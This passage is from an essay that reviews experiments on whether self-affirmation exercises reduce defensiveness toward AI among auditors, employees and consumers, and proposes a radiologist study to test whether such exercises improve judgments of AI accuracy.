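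This discounting disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skills. But the first experiment had no neutral group, so it could not show whether one exercise had reduced the discounting or the other had increased it. The 2007 studies of patriots and negotiators had the same weakness, because their comparison groups had recalled a failure.

The second experiment added a neutral group of auditors, who wrote about what they had noticed on their way to work. Affirmed auditors gave more weight to AI-reliant advice than this group did. This finding is the most useful because it suggests that affirmation can raise the weight auditors usually give such advice, not just undo the effect of reminding them of their weaknesses.

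Neither article reports how the neutral group compared with auditors who had written about their weakest skills. If the two groups discounted the advice equally, experienced auditors may already feel inadequate about their digital skills, without any reminder. The researchers seem to favour this view. Moone reports that they think disaffirmation may be almost the natural state for many auditors. In an earlier version of the work, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) similarly write that auditors belittled the AI-reliant specialist "absent self-affirmation".

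If the neutral group discounted the advice much less, reminders of weakness would be a large part of the problem, and a firm might achieve more by changing how it talks about training than by giving staff a writing exercise. The researchers suggest replacing "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack expertise, with "skill building", but neither experiment tested that change.

It also matters whether affirmation changed how auditors respond to AI in particular or to advice in general. Suppose neutral auditors give a weight of 0.5 to advice that relies little on AI and 0.3 to advice that relies on it heavily. If affirmation raises only the second weight, to 0.5, it has removed the reaction to AI. If it raises the weights to 0.7 and 0.5, it has made auditors more willing to follow any specialist. The weight on AI-reliant advice rises in both cases, so that increase alone can't show which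 explanation is right. The first experiment favours the first, because the discounting of AI-reliant advice disappeared instead of persisting at a higher level of trust.

Stirnkorb said that auditors were hard to recruit, so sample size may also be a problem. If the second experiment had 120 auditors in six equal groups, for example, it could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly five times the average effect of affirmation on acceptance of health warnings.

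### Other explanations for the auditors' behaviour

The exercise differed from the classic method, in which people affirm a value unrelated to the threat, such as their life outside work. An auditor who writes about her analytical skill is rehearsing reasons to trust her professional judgment, so the exercise may have worked by raising her confidence.

Confidence could make an auditor less or more likely to follow the specialist's advice. In the earlier advice experiments, American national security professionals gave little weight to anyone's advice, apparently because they trusted their own judgment, and confident auditors might do the same. But following this specialist meant telling a client's managers that their figure was wrong, and an auditor who had just recalled her strengths might feel more able to do that. If so, she should have been more willing to follow either kind of specialist,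 unless she thought AI-reliant advice would be harder to defend to the client.

An auditor who has just been thinking about her poor grasp of data analytics also has a legitimate reason to hesitate over AI-reliant advice, because she may be unable to check it. Commerford and Holman (2022) note in *Evidence specificity and auditors’ heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* that research and inspection reports have found auditors failing to test specialists' data and assumptions adequately. Peecher and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment.

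Auditors may resist AI even without a reminder of their weaknesses. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), auditors received evidence, from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist, that contradicted managers' estimates. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI. A threat to their identity could explain this, but so could doubts about the system.

One detail of the writing tasks supports defensiveness as the explanation. Auditors whose weakest skill was data analytics gave AI-reliant advice less weight after explaining why data analytics matters, even though the task should have improved their opinion of a specialist who used AI. Those who explained why analytical thinking matters were more open to the advice, though they might have been expected to favour human judgment. What the task implied about the auditors seems to have mattered more than the arguments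 they wrote.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by asking some auditors to write about their families, which would not make them more confident in their analytical skill or their ability to check an AI's work. If they also stopped discounting the advice, a threat to self-worth would be a much better explanation. But they might keep discounting it even if identity threat was the cause, since writing about an unrelated value had no detectable benefit in the French study of prejudice.

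The auditors' low ratings of the specialist's competence also resemble the way people in other experiments penalized colleagues who used AI. Those people usually hadn't been thinking about their own weaknesses right beforehand. An auditor might think a specialist is lazy for relying on software and still think the software is excellent. The published accounts of the experiments mention no ratings of the AI's ability, so the results do not show competence denial.

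No one told the auditors that AI outperforms them, either. The specialist had used AI to answer a question that auditors often pass to specialists anyway. A program that beat an experienced audit team at finding errors in a company's accounts would challenge the auditors' expertise much more directly.

These experiments have an advantage over the older ones on capital punishment because their question, unlike the older one, had a right answer. The managers' rate was too aggressive, so auditors who discounted the specialist's advice did their job worse. Peecher and colleagues point out that these auditors' defensiveness made them less sceptical of the client. But the specialist was right in every version, so an auditor who believed whatever the specialist said would have done as well as one who weighed the advice carefully.

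### Employees who read about robots

*The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-affirmation reduced fear of losing one's job. In the last of the paper's main studies, 400 full-time employees recruited online read either an article about robots in business or a travel article. They then ranked 11 values and characteristics, such as a sense of humour and relations with friends and family. Half wrote about why their first-ranked item was important to them, and the other half wrote about why their eighth-ranked item might be important to the average college student. They all then rated how insecure they felt about their jobs, from 1 to 7.

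| What employees read | Job insecurity after affirmation | Job insecurity after neutral writing |
|---|---|---|
| Article about robots | 3.31 | 4.24 |
| Travel article | 2.83 | 3.02 |

Affirmation lowered insecurity by 0.93 points among people who had read about robots and by a negligible 0.19 among the others, an interaction of 0.74 points (F(1, 396) = 5.20, p = 0.023). Steele's theory predicts this pattern, and the neutral writing task makes it clearer here than in the 2007 studies. But the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.4 points, so the interaction may be very small. Even if the true interaction is 0.74 points, another experiment of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

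The paper lists a preregistration for an earlier study but not for this one. Yam and colleagues ran another experiment on the benefits of affirmation but left it out to save space, offering to describe it to interested readers. A replication in the paper would have been valuable because the published interaction depends on a single sample.

The larger difficulty is that job insecurity is separate from beliefs about what robots can do. An employee may think robots are excellent and still feel safe because her firm will need someone to manage them.

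Affirmation made employees who read about robots feel safer, although the health experiments might have suggested the opposite. In those experiments, it made people slightly more willing to accept a warning that applied to them. The same effect here would have made employees readier to admit that robots might replace them. Perhaps affirmation calmed an exaggerated fear, since Yam and colleagues found no sign that American cities with more robots had higher unemployment. But it may also have made the article easier to dismiss, which would mean that employees became less open to evidence.

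One question in the study comes closer to measuring what people believed. It asked employees how much robotics would affect the future of business. Those who had read about robots averaged 5.13 out of 7, and the others averaged 4.75. The researchers used this question only to check that the article had made an impression, and did not compare people who had affirmed themselves with people who had not. They posted their data, so someone else could make that comparison. If affirmed readers thought robotics was as important as other readers did but felt safer, they were probably not dismissing the article.

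### Consumers and an announced AI system

In the advertising study described earlier, self-affirmation removed the penalty for presenting AI as a substitute for people. This suggests that the advertisement had threatened something people wanted to protect, but affirmation may instead have made them more forgiving of the company. Presenting AI as a substitute also doesn't necessarily imply that it is better than people, because a firm may choose it for being cheaper.

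In her master's dissertation, *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Nunes (2026) tested self-affirmation with 200 people with work experience. She recruited them mainly through social networks, personal contacts and questionnaire-sharing websites. Their average age was 28, and they came from 36 countries.

In the affirmation group, 92 people chose a value important to them at work, such as integrity or collaboration. They wrote three to five lines about why it mattered and when it had been relevant in their careers. The other 108 described their journey to work. Everyone then imagined getting an email from management about a new AI system that would help them with various tasks but might make some of their tasks redundant.

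Affirmation raised positive emotions by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Affirmed participants also scored 0.08 points higher on trust in the system, 0.19 higher on job insecurity and 0.11 lower on willingness to accept the system, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Since mood improved without a clear gain in trust, a better mood alone is unlikely to make people much more favourable to AI.

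The study was too small to show that affirmation has no effect on trust. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for trust of about −0.17 to 0.33 points, and the upper end would be a moderate benefit of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The result for acceptance is more discouraging, with an interval of about −0.36 to 0.14. Of the three possible influences Nunes examined (emotions, job insecurity and trust), only trust clearly predicted acceptance. People who trusted the system one point more were about half a point more willing to accept it.

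Nunes's results for job insecurity conflict with those of Yam and colleagues. In Yam's study, affirmation reduced insecurity by more than half a standard deviation among employees who had read about robots, whereas Nunes's figures make a reduction of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Several differences between the studies might explain this. Yam's employees affirmed themselves after reading about robots, but Nunes's participants did so before reading the email. Nunes's participants also affirmed a work value, and their email was about a helpful system, which may not have been very threatening.

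Nunes can't test that last explanation because everyone read the same email. The study had no unthreatened group for comparison, so even a rise in trust could not have shown that affirmation helps only threatened people. She also notes that her exercise was short and probably took more effort than describing a journey to work. Most people who dropped out did so around the writing task. If one task put off more people than the other, the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

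The table compares the tests. A dash marks a detail missing from the published summaries.

| | Auditors, first experiment | Auditors, second experiment | Employees and robots | Consumers and advertising | AI system at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Writing about one's weakest skills | Writing about one's weakest skills | Article about robots in business | AI presented as a substitute for people | Email about a new AI system, shown to everyone |
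| Type of affirmation | Strongest job skills | Strongest job skills | Most important personal value | — | Important work value |
| Control group | None with a neutral task | Wrote about their commute | Wrote about why a less important value might matter to others | — | Wrote about their commute |
| Main outcome | Use of advice and ratings of the specialist | Use of advice and ratings of the specialist | Job insecurity | Resistance to AI | Acceptance of AI, with trust, insecurity and mood |
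| Sample | — | — | 400 | — | 200 |
| Preregistration | — | — | None listed | — | None reported |
| Result | Affirmed auditors did not discount AI-reliant advice | Affirmed auditors gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group | Lower insecurity, mainly after the robot article | No penalty after affirmation | Better mood, no clear change in the rest |

The results are more encouraging than those of the political experiments, but the studies with positive results measured three different things: use of a specialist's advice, fear for one's job, and reactions to advertising. Only the auditor experiments combined an affirmation exercise with judgments about the quality of work that relied on AI.

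### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these studies gave people good evidence that a machine outperforms them and then scored how accurately they judged that evidence. Doing so would require a true claim and a correct answer to score their judgments against.

Suppose a program and a panel of radiologists have read the same 1,000 scans, and later tests have shown which patients had tumours. The program read 90% of the scans correctly and the panel 80%. Researchers show other radiologists the results for 200 scans chosen at random, then ask them to estimate how many of the remaining 800 the program and the panel each got right. A radiologist who takes the evidence seriously should put the program about 10 percentage points ahead. If she started out sceptical, she might reasonably estimate a slightly smaller lead.

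The researchers would ask what she expected before she saw any results, so they could allow for honest scepticism. They would pay her for accuracy. They would also keep her answers private, because the Upwork workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see their choices.

Next, researchers would have to vary the threat without changing the evidence. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) offers one model. In its first experiment, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with help from a colleague or ChatGPT. Some imagined asking for the help, and others imagined being offered it unprompted. Unrequested help made people feel more threatened, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help and expected the technology to improve their performance less. A preregistered second experiment with 571 people, which used only AI help,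 also found that unrequested help was more threatening.

Interrupting someone with an offer of help also annoys her and takes away some of her control, so the method would need changing for a study of evidence. It would be better to have half of the radiologists read the passage suggested earlier, on how central scan reading is to being a good doctor, and the other half read about an equally important skill that the program does not have. The researchers could use questions like those of Harari and Amir to check that the first passage was more threatening, but they should ask them only at the end, because asking about threat earlier might itself make people defensive.

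Before seeing the results, each radiologist would do one of three writing tasks. Some would affirm a value unrelated to work, as in the classic method, and others their strongest professional skill, as the auditors did. The rest would describe their journey to work. Nobody would write about a failure or a weakness. If the professional exercise were the only one that helped, confidence would be a likely explanation, and the researchers could measure confidence directly.

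For example, after the neutral task, unthreatened radiologists might estimate the program's lead at 8 points and threatened ones at 3. If affirmation reduces defensiveness, it should raise only the threatened group's estimate, to about 8. If it just makes people more generous, the unthreatened group's estimate might also rise, to 13, and that group would overestimate the program.

Scoring accuracy is important because accepting help from AI can leave people worse informed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right only about a third as often as people without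 AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

A study that measured only acceptance would have counted those participants as open to AI. The radiologists should therefore be able to answer "I don't know", and some should see a weak report on a program that is no better than the panel. This report might include only scans from the hospital where engineers developed the program, while the test scans come from elsewhere. If affirmation improves judgment, affirmed radiologists should judge the better program more accurately without being more easily misled by the weak report.

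To compare one kind of affirmation with the neutral task, the experiment would need roughly 600 people if the interaction were as large as the one among employees who read about robots (about 0.45 standard deviations), but 4,300 if the effect were as small as the one on acceptance of health messages. Adding a second kind of affirmation would increase both numbers. Telling half of the participants that the program's results came from a human team would show whether machines are especially threatening, but testing that difference would require four times as many people.

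Researchers could reduce the risk of wasting so much effort by first testing the threat without affirmation. About 350 radiologists would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in accuracy between threatened and unthreatened groups. If the threatened radiologists judged the program as accurately as the others, there would be little point in testing affirmation, because they would have no defensiveness for it to reduce.
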